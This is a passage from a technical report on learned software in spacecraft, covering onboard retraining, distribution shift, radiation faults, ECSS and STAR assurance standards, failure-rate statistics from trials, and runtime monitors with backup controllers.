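The operators also trained models on the satellite. One program grouped similar pictures without using labels. Another learned to recognise from light sensors when the Sun could damage the camera, a simple form of fault protection. Training on board avoids sending the data to Earth, but nobody on the ground tests the new model before it runs. This was acceptable on OPS-SAT because its simpler computer did not depend on these models. The satellite burned up in the atmosphere in May 2024.

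The designers of the HOPAS project wanted a learned agent to adjust a conventional attitude controller while the satellite was operating. In such a design, the usual formula still computes the torque, and the agent changes only its settings, such as the constants k_p and k_d. This is a smaller step than replacing the formula with a network, because engineers can restrict the agent to a range of settings they already trust.

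Even if each setting within these limits is safe when held constant, the craft can become unstable if the agent keeps switching between them. For example, the agent might lower k_p whenever the craft swings away from its target and raise it whenever the craft swings back. The craft then swings further out under the weak setting and returns faster under the strong one. If the braking term is too small, each swing will be larger than the last. Engineers therefore need to limit how quickly the agent can change the settings, as well as the settings themselves.

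HOPAS never ran in closed loop in orbit, only in simulation and ground tests. In closed loop, the agent's changes affect the satellite's motion and so the agent's next inputs. The German LeLaR project and a US Air Force flight put learned attitude control into orbit in 2025 and 2026.

Payload networks run in an open loop and controllers in a closed one, which is another reason not to treat a payload network's record as evidence about a controller. A cloud filter's mistake on one picture does not make the next picture harder, but a controller's mistake moves the craft, possibly into a situation that its training did not cover. Shadow mode therefore gives less information about a controller than about a filter, because it records what the controller would have done in situations that another controller created.

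### When the view from orbit changes

The Φ-Sat-1 network's trouble with ice is an example of distribution shift. A satellite photographs new scenes, and its camera gradually changes as pixels fail, sensors become noisier and stray light produces flares. Retraining the network on new pictures labeled by a person can help, but a small satellite can transmit only a few pictures, so someone has to choose the ones that would improve the network most.

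Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, developed a method for choosing them. They tested it on a network that estimated the position and orientation of a model spacecraft from pictures. This test stood in for an experiment on Slingshot 1, a small satellite whose cameras face a model spacecraft.

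The method first estimates how uncertain the network's answer is for each picture. Training fixes some combinations of weights tightly and leaves others almost free to change. The software estimates how much the answer would change if the almost free combinations shifted slightly. A large change means that the training data give little support for the answer.

It would be wasteful simply to pick the most uncertain pictures, because they may all show the same problem. Banerjee and colleagues therefore represent what each picture could teach the network as an arrow, Lᵢ. Similar pictures have arrows that point the same way. The software then chooses a few pictures and gives each a weight cᵢ so as to make this error small:

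‖Σ Lᵢ − Σ cᵢLᵢ‖²

The first sum is what the network would learn from every picture, and the second is what it would learn from the chosen ones. For example, suppose two pictures show the same lens flare and have identical arrows of length 1. A third shows the Earth in the background and has an arrow of length 0.8 at right angles to the others. The two flare pictures are the most uncertain, but choosing both would teach the network nothing about the Earth. The software can instead choose one flare picture with a weight of 2 and the Earth picture with a weight of 1. The error is then zero without the second flare picture.

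The team trained the network on 300 simulated pictures with empty space in the background. They then gave it 100 batches of 20 pictures, some with the Earth in view or a lens flare, and made as many as 10% of the pixels faulty as the test went on. After each batch, they retrained the network on the pictures their method chose. The method did about as well as labelling every picture, with half the labels. It also did better than choosing pictures at random or choosing those the network was least sure about. Even when allowed to choose 75% of the pictures, it never chose more than about 60%.

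The labels in this test were always correct and arrived before the next batch, which would rarely happen in orbit. Even half of 2,000 pictures is a lot to transmit. SpIRIT, an Australian CubeSat, could transmit about 1 MB a day, and each of its full pictures was 6 to 7 MB. At that rate, sending 1,000 pictures would take about 18 years.

### Retraining without sending down the pictures

*Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes how SpIRIT's team at the University of Melbourne got round this limit. The team had trained its cloud detector on 76,800 Sentinel-2 pictures, which were sharper than those from SpIRIT's small cameras. The satellite took 128 pictures and at first sent down only the detector's scores, the times and the locations. Software on the ground then used historical weather data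 to look up the cloud cover at 36 points around each location. If the points roughly agreed, the software labelled the picture; otherwise, the satellite sent down a thumbnail for a person to label.

The team then chose the 10 pictures on which the detector and the labels disagreed most and sent up only the labels for those pictures. The satellite already had the pictures, so it could retrain the detector itself. It adjusted only the last layer of the network, which reduced the computing needed and limited how far the detector could change.

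ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* reported an earlier experiment in which Oxford University and Trillium Technologies trained a cloud detector aboard a D-Orbit spacecraft. That detector learned from Sentinel-2 pictures that people had prepared on Earth, whereas SpIRIT's learned from pictures the satellite had taken itself.

Before the spacecraft failed, Joukhadar and colleagues compared the old and new detectors on 20 other pictures. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.871 higher for the new detector. This implies that the old detector had found at most one of the 17 cloudy pictures, an example of distribution shift. A program that called all 20 pictures cloudy would have scored 0.919, so the new detector's score is much less impressive than it looks.

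The other measure, the chance that the detector scores a cloudy picture higher than a clear one, rose by 0.510. The 17 cloudy and three clear pictures make 51 pairs, so the new detector ranked 26 more pairs correctly than the old one. All 51 pairs depend on the same three clear pictures. Even if the new detector had labelled those three correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-discard rate would be 63%. Also, 16 of the 20 labels came from weather data, so the test partly measured agreement with the weather data used to retrain the detector. The flight is good evidence that a satellite can update a network with very little communication, but weak evidence that the update made the network a useful filter.

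### Slow processors and flipped bits

A CubeSat's power supply limits the size of the neural networks it can run. Giuffrida and colleagues note that a general graphics processor can draw up to 100 watts, compared with 1.8 watts for their network on the Myriad 2. Phillip Cunio of George Mason University, whom Durrett interviewed in *Autonomy On Orbit*, expects any processor in orbit to be several generations behind the best on the ground. This gap limits what a satellite can do between pictures, as well as safety measures such as running a second network as a check.

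Radiation causes a different problem. A charged particle that passes through a memory chip can flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The effect on a neural network depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit number of the kind the Myriad 2 uses has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the finer digits. Take a weight of 0.5:

- If the last of the fine digits flips, the weight becomes about 0.5005, and the network's answer will hardly change.
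- If the highest exponent bit flips, the weight becomes 32,768, and its unit may overwhelm all the others.

Before launch, the Φ-Sat-1 network had about 2 MB of stored data, or roughly 17 million bits. Most bit flips would be harmless. But one layer kept only the highest value from each group of units, so if a flip produced a huge false value, that layer would pass it straight on to the final decision.

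Engineers can defend against this without understanding the network. The computer can keep a protected copy of the weights, regularly recompute a checksum (a short number computed from the stored data) and reload the weights if it has changed. It can also keep three copies of each bit and take a majority vote, which takes three times the memory. Φ-Sat-1's developers tested the chip's resistance to radiation before the flight. For a payload, a few bad labels before the weights are reloaded are usually tolerable. An attitude controller computes a new torque several times a second and may send many wrong commands before the next check, so it also needs limits on its output.

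### The case for moving faster

Martin Halliwell (2026) argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, an opinion article from August, that the space industry cannot keep taking such small steps. He contends that growing satellite constellations will become increasingly difficult for people to run, and asks whether the industry will let AI help. He was chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES from 2011 to 2019, according to the Space.com profile *Martin Halliwell*, so he knows the work. He also has a financial interest, as a partner in a private equity firm that invests in space companies.

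According to Kratos' *AI-enabled autonomous mission operations*, SpaceX had over 9,000 satellites in orbit by late December 2025. Its second-generation satellites fired their thrusters 84,990 times in six months, or about once every three minutes, mostly to avoid other objects. If a fleet doubles in size, the number of pairs of satellites that could collide roughly quadruples. Cunio expects one operator to supervise many satellites at once and step in only when something goes wrong.

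However, SpaceX already makes these manoeuvres without direct human input. Engineers can write collision avoidance as orbit calculations and a limit on acceptable risk, so a growing fleet needs more automation but not necessarily more machine learning. The case for machine learning is stronger in jobs that are hard to write as rules, such as finding unusual behaviour in telemetry. Even there, a larger fleet makes the job harder, because a detector that raises 33 false alarms a day on one satellite would raise 33,000 a day across a thousand.

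A fleet helps a cautious operator by producing evidence quickly. At SpaceX's rate, a fleet would complete 300 manoeuvres in about 15 hours. If all of them succeeded, the operator could normally conclude that the failure rate was below 1%. An operator could start with a few satellites and add more as the results came in. But satellites with the same software share its faults. A solar storm or a bad update could make hundreds fail on the same day, and the operator could not have predicted this from 300 successes in calm conditions.

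Halliwell's critics mostly accept that satellites will do more for themselves, but they worry about what happens after a mistake. Cunio wants investigators to be able to reconstruct an autonomous decision, and suggests examining the inputs and results when the reasoning is hard to see. He also wants operators to publish records of incidents. This would help with learned software in particular, because one company may see too few failures to recognise a pattern. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, adds that AI models cope badly with unprecedented events, and concludes that people should keep the final decision. That works when the decision can wait, but not for a collision warning when no operator is free, which is the situation that worries Halliwell.

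At an industry panel in February, covered by SatNews (2026), Alan Campbell of Amazon Web Services proposed that every autonomous program should carry a signature that others can verify, and that it should stop if the signature is wrong. Operators can use a signature to confirm that a satellite is running the version they approved, but not that the version works well. Requiring signatures also conflicts with training on board, because nobody on the ground had seen the weights of SpIRIT's retrained network and so nobody could have signed them in advance. An operator could instead sign the training program and its limits, then test the new weights in shadow mode before putting them into use.

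### What a payload network has to prove

A cloud filter must first work on pictures from its own camera. Shadow mode is a good way to test this, but the sample has to be large enough. If a filter wrongly rejects 17 of 1,000 clear pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate on clear pictures runs from about 1.0% to 2.7%. A mission that studies ice needs a separate count for icy scenes, since an average over the whole Earth would hide the problem Giuffrida and colleagues found.

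The filter should also do better than a weather forecast, which operators could use to cancel pictures of places that will probably be cloudy. SpIRIT's team labelled most of its test pictures from weather data alone. A network in orbit is worth the power and testing it needs only if it saves noticeably more good pictures than the forecast does.

Operators also need to know that the payload cannot disturb the bus. They can test this on the ground by crashing the network, overheating the payload, filling its memory, and cutting its power during an update. Each time, the satellite should stay pointed and in contact, and the previous version of the network should still load.

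Dynamic targeting needs one more test, because its labels can make the satellite turn. Engineers can replace the network with a program that outputs random labels and confirm that the satellite never points its camera at the Sun, drains its battery or misses a radio contact. If the satellite passes, its safety does not depend on the network being right. A network that commands the reaction wheels directly would fail this test, since random torques would soon make the satellite tumble.

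## Standards and evidence for learned flight software, 2018 to 2026

Before a learned program can control a spacecraft, someone has to approve it. On an agency mission this is usually a review board advised by safety engineers, and on a commercial satellite it may be the operator's chief engineer. Approvers need to know which rules the software meets and how often it is likely to fail. Both are hard to determine for a neural network, partly because agencies wrote their rules for conventional software.

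### Binding rules and guidance

NASA projects must follow the agency's software engineering requirements and its software safety standard. European projects mostly follow the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of ESA, national space agencies and industry. These standards become binding when a customer writes them into a contract. Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues (2025), in *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics*, note that none of these documents accounts for machine learning. A learned program still has to comply with them, even where they require something it lacks, such as program logic that a reviewer can inspect.

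The documents on learned software in space are guidance. The most detailed is ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (November 2024), which advises projects to apply the ordinary standards as far as they can and leave out only the activities that machine learning makes impossible. At the time, no space agency had finished a standard for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. Ten months later, Petrucci (2025), in *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, still found no universally accepted standard for validating safety-critical machine learning in space.

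This leaves approvers a lot of discretion. As long as the project meets the binding rules, they can accept a network whose developers ignored every recommendation or turn down one whose developers followed them all.

### The STAR levels

Space agencies grade technology by its readiness, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in missions) that NASA began developing in the 1970s. In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues argued that this scale does not suit autonomy because it assumes that people with judgement and values are in control. An autonomous system takes over some of their authority, so they also have to trust it. The alternative, the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels, came from a group that the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, set up in 2019.

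There are nine levels of readiness and nine of trust. Readiness covers four aspects of a system: assurance (how thoroughly tests have shown that it works correctly), context (how closely its test environment matches its real role), implementation (how finished the code is), and operations (how well its operators can work with it). The trust level depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. The designer's opinion is enough for levels 1 and 2. A tester has to agree at levels 3 and 4, and an operator has to agree from level 5 onwards.

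Hobbs and colleagues illustrate both scales with an imaginary company that trains a neural network with reinforcement learning to dock one satellite, the chaser, with another.

| Level | Readiness of the docking system | Trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company has a concept and has considered some risks | The designer finds the approach reasonable |
| 2 | The network docks a simulated point with no size or orientation; researchers measure fuel and time | It behaves in simulation as the designer expects |
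| 3 | The simulation adds three-dimensional motion and orientation; engineers compare safety monitors | A tester accepts it in simulation |
| 4 | A detailed simulation includes the forces of contact; operators watch and comment | A tester accepts it in many conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
| 5 | The network runs on a flight-like processor and steers a stand-in for the spacecraft on the ground | An operator accepts it on the stand-in |
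| 6 | Engineers install it on the real spacecraft hardware and test it with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator accepts it on that hardware |
| 7 | The chaser flies in orbit and practises with a partner that exists only in a computer | An operator accepts it for planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Two real satellites dock repeatedly, from different angles and in different light | An operator accepts it for many tasks and starting positions |
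| 9 | It has succeeded in several programmes and engineers monitor it continuously | Operators in general accept it and ask for it |

If the trust score is higher than the readiness score, operators may rely on the system in situations it cannot handle, and if it is lower, they may refuse to use a system that works. People also tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes an error. In one study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, a pilot thought that one mistake would probably make pilots switch a system off.

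The main weakness of the levels as a basis for approval is that they contain no numbers. Level 8 calls for a growing range of tests in orbit but sets no minimum number of dockings or maximum failure rate, so one company could claim it after ten dockings and another after a thousand. The published text also seems to describe the code at level 7 incorrectly, as an early prototype, repeating level 3 word for word even though level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

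The STAR levels also have no rule for what happens after retraining. An earlier scale for machine learning, which Hobbs and colleagues summarise in an appendix, moves a level 9 system back to level 7 after any change. Under the STAR levels, a company that retrained its docking network for a heavier satellite could argue that the network was still at level 9.

### Gaining trust in steps

In shadow mode, a program makes decisions on live data but does not act on them, which removes the danger of a wrong command. The program could still slow down other software or corrupt that software's data. Engineers can reduce this risk with ordinary measures, such as the memory limit that JPL set for AEGIS.

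At level 8, the docking example uses a variation of shadow mode in which the chaser works out what it would do in each phase and asks its operators for permission before acting. ECSS also recommends shadow mode for software updates, followed by a gradual handover in which the new version handles a small share of cases at first. For example, the operator of a 500-satellite constellation might install a new network on five satellites and then on 50.

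Shadow mode can hide a learned controller's faults because a conventional controller is still steering. In shadow mode, a network that always commands 20% too much torque makes the same 20% error each time, and the craft turns normally. If the network were in control, the craft would overshoot, the network would respond with another excessive torque, and the swings might grow or die away. Engineers have to let the network's commands take effect, at least in a simulator, to find out which.

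Hobbs and colleagues describe a way of doing this for two spacecraft, borrowed from drone testing:

1. Both spacecraft exist only in a simulator.
2. A physical stand-in on the ground, such as a model on an air bearing, takes the place of one of them.
3. A real spacecraft in orbit manoeuvres around a simulated partner. It receives invented data about the partner's position and fires its own thrusters in response.
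4. Two real spacecraft fly at a safe distance but receive data that places them closer together. They might be 50 km apart and behave as if they were 1 km apart.
5. The two spacecraft approach each other for real.

The third step tests the network with real thrusters, delays and fuel use, and the worst likely outcome is wasted fuel. But the partner spacecraft is simulated, so the sensors that find it and the forces when the two spacecraft touch remain untested until the last step.

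Operators can come to trust an autonomous system sooner than the evidence justifies. When ESA tested an autonomous rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, the operations team came to trust it after several days of good performance and began giving it more complex tasks. That was reasonable in a desert, where people could recover the rover, but a few good days would be weak grounds for doing the same on Mars.

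### What the European handbook advises

The ECSS handbook covers software in criticality categories B, C and D, but not category A, which includes functions that lives depend on. The category depends on how severe a failure would be and whether anything else could compensate for it. These letters are separate from NASA's classes for missions and software.

| Worst effect of a failure | Category without a backup | Category with a backup |
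|---|---|---|
| Loss of life, or a failure that spreads to other systems | A | B |
| Loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major loss of performance | C | D |
| Minor loss of performance | D | D |

Losing attitude control can end a mission, so a neural network that controls attitude without a backup is in category B. If a conventional controller can take over in time, the network drops to category C, but the conventional controller is then in category B. In effect, the backup moves the stricter requirements from the network to software that engineers know how to check. ECSS advises "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", and calls an arrangement of conventional monitors and backups a safety cage.

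Petrucci suggests what evidence each category should require. Category C needs only basic testing and documentation. Category B also needs checks on the training data and an independent team to verify the model, and Category A needs mathematical proof, redundancy and continuous monitoring. If an agency combined this scheme with the handbook's table, a project could avoid an independent check of its network by adding a backup. That is sensible if the backup works, but the part that engineers understand least would get less scrutiny. Petrucci's own summary of the categories is stricter and puts mission-critical failures in Category A.

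Much of the ECSS handbook is about data. It advises developers to divide their examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers, and a test set that they use only once, at the end. It suggests a split of 80%, 10% and 10% for fewer than 10,000 examples, and 98%, 1% and 1% for more than a million. The smaller share is enough because a test's precision depends on the number of examples, and 1% of a million is 10,000. The handbook also advises against putting artificially altered copies in the test set. The reported test of the Φ-Sat-1 cloud filter did not follow this advice, since it included the training pictures and a noisy copy of every picture.

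Developers should also define the operational design domain, the range of conditions the software must handle. For an attitude controller, this might be rotation rates up to 2 degrees per second, wheel speeds up to 80% of the maximum, and a moment of inertia within 10% of its expected value. Engineers can then check whether the data cover the whole range and test difficult conditions separately, such as icy scenes for the Φ-Sat-1 filter.

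The ECSS handbook's rule of thumb that an F1 score above 0.9 usually means very good performance is too simple to use for approval. A program that labelled every one of SpIRIT's test pictures cloudy would have scored above 0.9. Elsewhere, the handbook does warn developers to choose a measure that suits the data and the task.

### Proof for every input

A mathematical proof can cover every input within a range, including those that engineers never test. ECSS describes a method that calculates limits on a network's output. For example, suppose a single unit computes a torque u = 0.5θ − 0.3ω, where θ is the pointing error and ω is the rate of rotation, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The torque will therefore always lie between −0.8 and 0.8. If the wheels can safely supply a torque of up to 1 in either direction, this unit can never command more than they can safely supply.

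The calculation gets harder with more layers. Suppose two units both output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But a method that tracks only the range of each unit gives a range of 0 to 1 for both, and therefore −1 to 1 for the difference. Over many layers, such overestimates can make a safe network look unsafe. More exact methods also track how the units depend on each other, but they need much more computation. ECSS considers proof difficult for all but trivial networks and recommends confirming the results by sampling.

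A proof also needs a precise property to prove, which Goodloe calls an actionable specification. Examples include a torque limit and a requirement that small changes in an image leave its label unchanged. However, a network can respect its torque limit and still leave the craft spinning, because stopping the spin also depends on the wheels, the sensors and the craft's motion. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review covering 203 application papers, Lu (2026) also distinguishes properties of the network from properties of the whole spacecraft under its control. An approver should therefore ask which of the two a proof covers.

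### What the handbook leaves out

The handbook concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning. It discusses reinforcement learning only briefly, although engineers use it to train most learned attitude controllers. It also omits onboard training, which ECSS considered unlikely in the near future even though OPS-SAT's operators had already done it.

ESA sees its verification project with KP Labs and Airbus as a step towards extending the handbook. The companies are to produce a plan, recommendations and testing software, then try them on telemetry monitoring, Earth observation and navigation from camera images. Navigation is the closest to flight control, because a wrong position estimate can send a spacecraft the wrong way. The hardest case is a network that commands wheels or thrusters, and even a successful project would not provide a worked example of one.

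### Turning tests into an argument

Approvers may receive thousands of test results and still not know whether the system is safe. A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a written argument that connects the overall claim to the evidence step by step. *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (Smith, Feather and colleagues, 2020) describes one that JPL used for planning software it was adding to a CubeSat already in orbit. The satellite and the experiment were small enough to make a safety case practical.

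Gasperski and colleagues are preparing a safety case for a program that monitors telemetry from space robots and advises operators on the ground. The case rests on two claims, that the program's actions are limited and that the system is safer with the program than without it. The second claim has to hold whether the program catches an anomaly, misses one or raises a false alarm. For each situation, the team lists reasons to doubt the claim, such as operators becoming complacent, and looks for evidence to answer them.

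Some of the evidence comes from tests that alter an input in a way that should not affect the answer. For example, a program that recognises a recording as normal should still do so when the recording is shifted by one second. In early results, the best models failed 30 of 150 such tests and 30 of 150 in each of four other groups, which suggests that the same cases or models may have been failing each time.

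The team also tried combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of values for any small group of inputs. Three on/off inputs allow eight possible tests, but four of them (001, 010, 111 and 100) cover every pair of values. The monitoring program passed all 21 tests that covered single inputs and 96.6% of the 3,970 that covered groups of four. However, it recognised only half of the normal cases in the larger set. The overall pass rate was still high because nearly all the tests contained an anomaly. In operation, nearly all telemetry would be normal, and a program that flagged half of the normal telemetry would be useless.

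### A rover and a search for life

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, developed a general framework for deciding how far to trust an AI system. In this framework, the trust required depends on how complex the algorithm is, how critical its task is and how independently it acts. The corporation also asks engineers to show clearly how the algorithm will do its task.

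*Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* describes how the corporation and JPL applied the framework to two JPL projects, MAARS and OWLS. MAARS is a set of learned programs meant to make a rover safer and more productive. OWLS is a set of instruments and software for finding life on an icy moon. It would examine samples with microscopes and a mass spectrometer, then summarise the data and choose what to send to Earth first.

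*Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* (Amini, Ono and colleagues, 2022) reports that the framework needed considerable changes to suit space missions. The new version uses how critical the mission is and who has a stake in it to estimate how much trust is required. Hobbs and colleagues report that the work also identified two groups the general framework had missed: the mission's scientists and the wider scientific community that uses its data.

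The second group matters most for OWLS. Engineers will probably notice if a rover's software misjudges a slope, but nobody would learn that the OWLS software had discarded the only images of a living cell, because the spacecraft would keep working normally. The software could also send back only the images that look most like life. Scientists would then not know how many images of similar-looking dust specks it had not sent, so other researchers would be right to doubt a discovery based on that selection.

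Payload software can be as critical as flight software. OWLS belongs to the payload, but if it sends home the wrong data from an icy moon, the mission has failed as completely as if it had lost power. The European table therefore puts its software in category B unless something can compensate for its errors. *Distributed Instruments for Planetary Surface Science* (2024) suggests two partial remedies for autonomous instruments: the software should report why it sent one set of data before another, and it should include some context, such as several minutes of recordings before and after a large quake. Sending a random sample of the rejected data would also help, as it would with a cloud filter.

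### How many trials are enough?

The simplest evidence about reliability is a run of trials without a failure. If a controller fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

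| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten successes do not clearly rule out a failure rate as high as 26%, although that is not the most likely rate. Still, ten trials would miss many serious faults. A controller that fails once in 20 manoeuvres has a 60% chance of completing ten without a failure.

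Showing that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 manoeuvres takes about 3,000 successes in a row. A satellite in low orbit could complete these in about 200 days by making one test manoeuvre per orbit. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials if engineers left the software unchanged; if they fixed the fault, the count would strictly have to restart from zero. Testing cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. ECSS quotes an aviation target of less than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take about 340,000 years of flight without an accident.

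The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the controller will meet and that each adds new information. A network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same input, so running an identical simulation 3,000 times counts as one trial. Flights are more varied, but manoeuvres on the same day have the same temperature, wheel condition and sunlight. If a satellite makes 300 successful manoeuvres in ten sessions, the upper bound is between 1%, if every manoeuvre counts separately, and 26%, if each session counts once.

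### When evidence carries over

Almost no mission can run 3,000 trials on its own spacecraft, so approvers have to rely partly on evidence from simulators, other spacecraft and other functions. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe the situation without such evidence as a "trust gap", in which operators will not trust a system without more tests and will not allow more tests of a system they do not trust.

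Their own project is one of the best arguments for accepting evidence from ground tests. The team trained a network to choose where a CubeSat should point and tested it in thousands of simple simulations, then ran ten tests on the flight processor and eight with real control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle. In flight, the satellite behaved much as it had in the ground tests, and its orientation usually stayed within 5 degrees of the predictions.

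The team ran the simulations used in the comparison after the flight, with the satellite's actual starting conditions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct forecast made in advance. The hardware tests did not include faulty sensors or wheels. The flight therefore supports using ground tests to predict normal behaviour, but it provides no evidence that they can predict how a network will respond to a fault.

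More simulation cannot close that gap, because the simulator would not reproduce every flight failure. If the simulated cases are as varied as the real ones, 3,000 successes put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of failures the simulator would reproduce, but no bound on the rate of those it would miss. Only tests with more of the real equipment, and eventually flights, can bound the rate of those failures, and ten successful flights leave an upper bound of 26%.

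Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. Suppose a controller's record on a CubeSat suggests a failure rate of about 1% per manoeuvre, and engineers want to use the same type of controller on a larger craft. They think there is a 90% chance that it will do equally well and a 10% chance that they have overlooked a difference that would make it fail half the time. Ten successes on the larger craft would reduce that 10% to about 0.01%. A few trials are very informative here because, given the earlier record, the engineers are only unsure whether such a difference exists.

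If the difference would instead raise the failure rate from 1% to 5%, the same ten successes would lower the 10% only to about 7%. Borrowed evidence and a short trial can therefore rule out a large mismatch, but not a moderate one. The result also depends on the engineers' 90% estimate, which they may have based on little more than optimism.

That estimate is easiest to defend when engineers can list what has changed and test each change. The list might contain only small differences in the wheels and sensors for two satellites of the same design, but it is much longer for two different functions. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes the research behind the CubeSat network. That work included learned controllers for a hypothetical inspection of another spacecraft. It gave the later team methods for training and monitoring, but the pointing network needed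 its own tests.

Lin and Logsdon (2026), in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, warn that results for a model do not automatically apply to the autonomous system that contains it. A network that passes all its tests may still receive its sensor readings half a second late because another program is using the processor.

Licensing learned systems the way authorities license pilots would not avoid these problems. A pilot shows a few skills in an examination, and the examiner infers that the pilot will cope with many other situations. Goodloe notes that this inference works partly because candidates bring years of life experience and often a long apprenticeship. Nobody yet knows how to test a network for the equivalent, so an examiner has less reason to assume that it will handle situations outside the exam.

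*Developing a Unified Verification and Validation Activity Standard at JPL* (2026) reports that tailoring verification to each mission has led to fragmented methods at JPL, which limit reuse and learning between projects. If one mission counts every wheel command as a trial and another counts only complete turns, nobody can add their results together. Common definitions of a trial and a failure would let later missions use earlier results without repeating the trials.

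Building on past success is a well-tried way to manage risk, but participants at a 2023 space conference asked whether missions designed around autonomy need a different approach (ASCEND, 2023). The usual approach can work for a controller that will make thousands of similar turns, because each flight adds to a record that approvers can use. It works much less well for a landing on an unexplored moon, which happens once and in conditions that no earlier flight has matched. Approvers of such a landing have to judge the simulator, the list of differences and the backup instead.

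## Runtime monitors and backup controllers, from the 1990s to 2026

Engineers can let a neural network control a spacecraft without proving that all its commands are safe, provided they have a good enough backup controller. A monitor between the network and the reaction wheels or thrusters checks each command, and the simpler backup controller takes over if a command would endanger the spacecraft. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the backup controller work, and both can be short, conventional programs.

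This arrangement, called runtime assurance, could greatly reduce the testing a mission needs. To show by tests alone that a controller endangers its craft less than once in 10,000 manoeuvres, engineers need about 30,000 manoeuvres without a failure. If a network makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of manoeuvres, the monitor catches every mistake, and the backup fails in 1% of rescues, the craft is also in danger once in 10,000 manoeuvres, but engineers can check each 1% figure with about 300 trials. This calculation assumes that the network and the backup fail independently, which is not always true.

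### Simplex and the upgrade problem

Simplex, an influential early design, was meant for factories and military systems. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it so that operators could replace control software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the design. One of its examples is a factory manager who refused a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

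The usual protection against computer failures was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority output. This makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system follows the faulty output.

Simplex avoids this by checking the equipment's behaviour instead of comparing the controllers' outputs. The two controllers may give different commands as long as both keep the equipment within stated limits, so one can be complex and efficient and the other simple and reliable.

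A trusted program called the safety unit handles all communication between the new software and the equipment, so a faulty controller cannot bypass it. The safety unit can also have priority on the processor, in case the new software gets stuck in a loop. Before a new controller takes over, it runs in what is now called shadow mode until its output settles.

The developers demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to change the control program while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but not make it worse. This tested the monitor well, but a pendulum has simple, well-known physics, and its backup controller never has to handle a broken thruster.

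"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) described the general principle, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. For example, a computer can sort a list with a fast but unproven program, check that the result is in order with nothing missing, and use a slow, proven program if the check fails. A spacecraft is harder to protect because nobody can undo a thruster firing, so the monitor has to predict where a command will lead.

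### Taking over in time

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how to make this prediction. Its main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The monitor works the same way whether the main controller is a person or a neural network, because it uses only the aircraft's motion and the ground ahead.

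A monitor cannot wait until the craft breaks a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it. For a spacecraft approaching another at speed v, with a maximum braking acceleration b, the distance needed to stop is

v² / 2b

One of the paper's simulated spacecraft has a mass of 50 kg and a maximum thrust of 0.5 newtons in each direction, so b is 0.01 m/s². If we ignore orbital motion, it needs 50 m to stop from 1 m/s. The backup must take over before the craft is that close, with some extra distance for delays.

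For simple motion like this, engineers can work out all the safe combinations of distance and speed in advance. For more complicated motion, the monitor can simulate the backup during the flight:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the craft will be after carrying it out.
3. From that point, it simulates the backup controller for a set time.
4. If the simulated craft reaches a known safe state without breaking a limit, the command goes through.
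5. Otherwise, the backup takes control immediately.

If the simulation is accurate, each accepted command leaves the craft with an escape route. The software that plans the escape does not have to be reliable, because if it fails to find a new route, the craft can follow the last one that the monitor checked.

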